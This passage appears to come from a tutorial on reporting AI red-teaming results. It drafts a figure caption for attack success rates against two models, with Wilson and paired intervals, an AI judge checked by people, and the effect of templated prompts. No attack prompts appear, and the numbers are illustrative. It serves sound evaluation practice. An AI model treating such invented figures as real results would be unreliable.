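The caption also has to describe the judge. Suppose an AI judge scored all 800 responses, and people then read the 32 it had flagged and agreed with every verdict. They also read 100 of the unflagged responses from each model and found nothing harmful. If the 400 prompts were unrelated, the caption could read:

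> The left panel shows attack success rates for models A and B on the same 400 prompts, with one attempt per prompt. Attacks succeeded 12 times against A (3%, 95% Wilson interval 1.7% to 5.2%) and 20 times against B (5%, 3.3% to 7.6%). The right panel shows that B's rate was 2 percentage points higher (paired 95% interval 0.3 to 3.7). Attacks succeeded against both models on 10 prompts, only against A on 2, and only against B on 10. An AI judge scored every response. People confirmed all 32 successes and found no missed ones among 200 other responses. The intervals account for the choice of prompts and randomness in the responses, but not for harmful responses that the judge missed, other attack methods, repeated attempts, or differences between these prompts and real attacks.

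This is long for a caption, at about 120 words, but every sentence gives information that could change a reader's conclusion. The four-way split matters most for the comparison because it lets readers recalculate the paired interval and see that the difference depends on only 12 prompts. With so few, the interval also depends somewhat on the method used. A method that combines the Wilson intervals with the correlation between the models gives about 0.2 to 4.1 points instead of 0.3 to 3.7.

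If the prompts came from 40 templates, the developer would have to state this in the caption and use the wider intervals calculated earlier. The interval for the difference would then include zero, so the developer could no longer say that the test showed B was more vulnerable.
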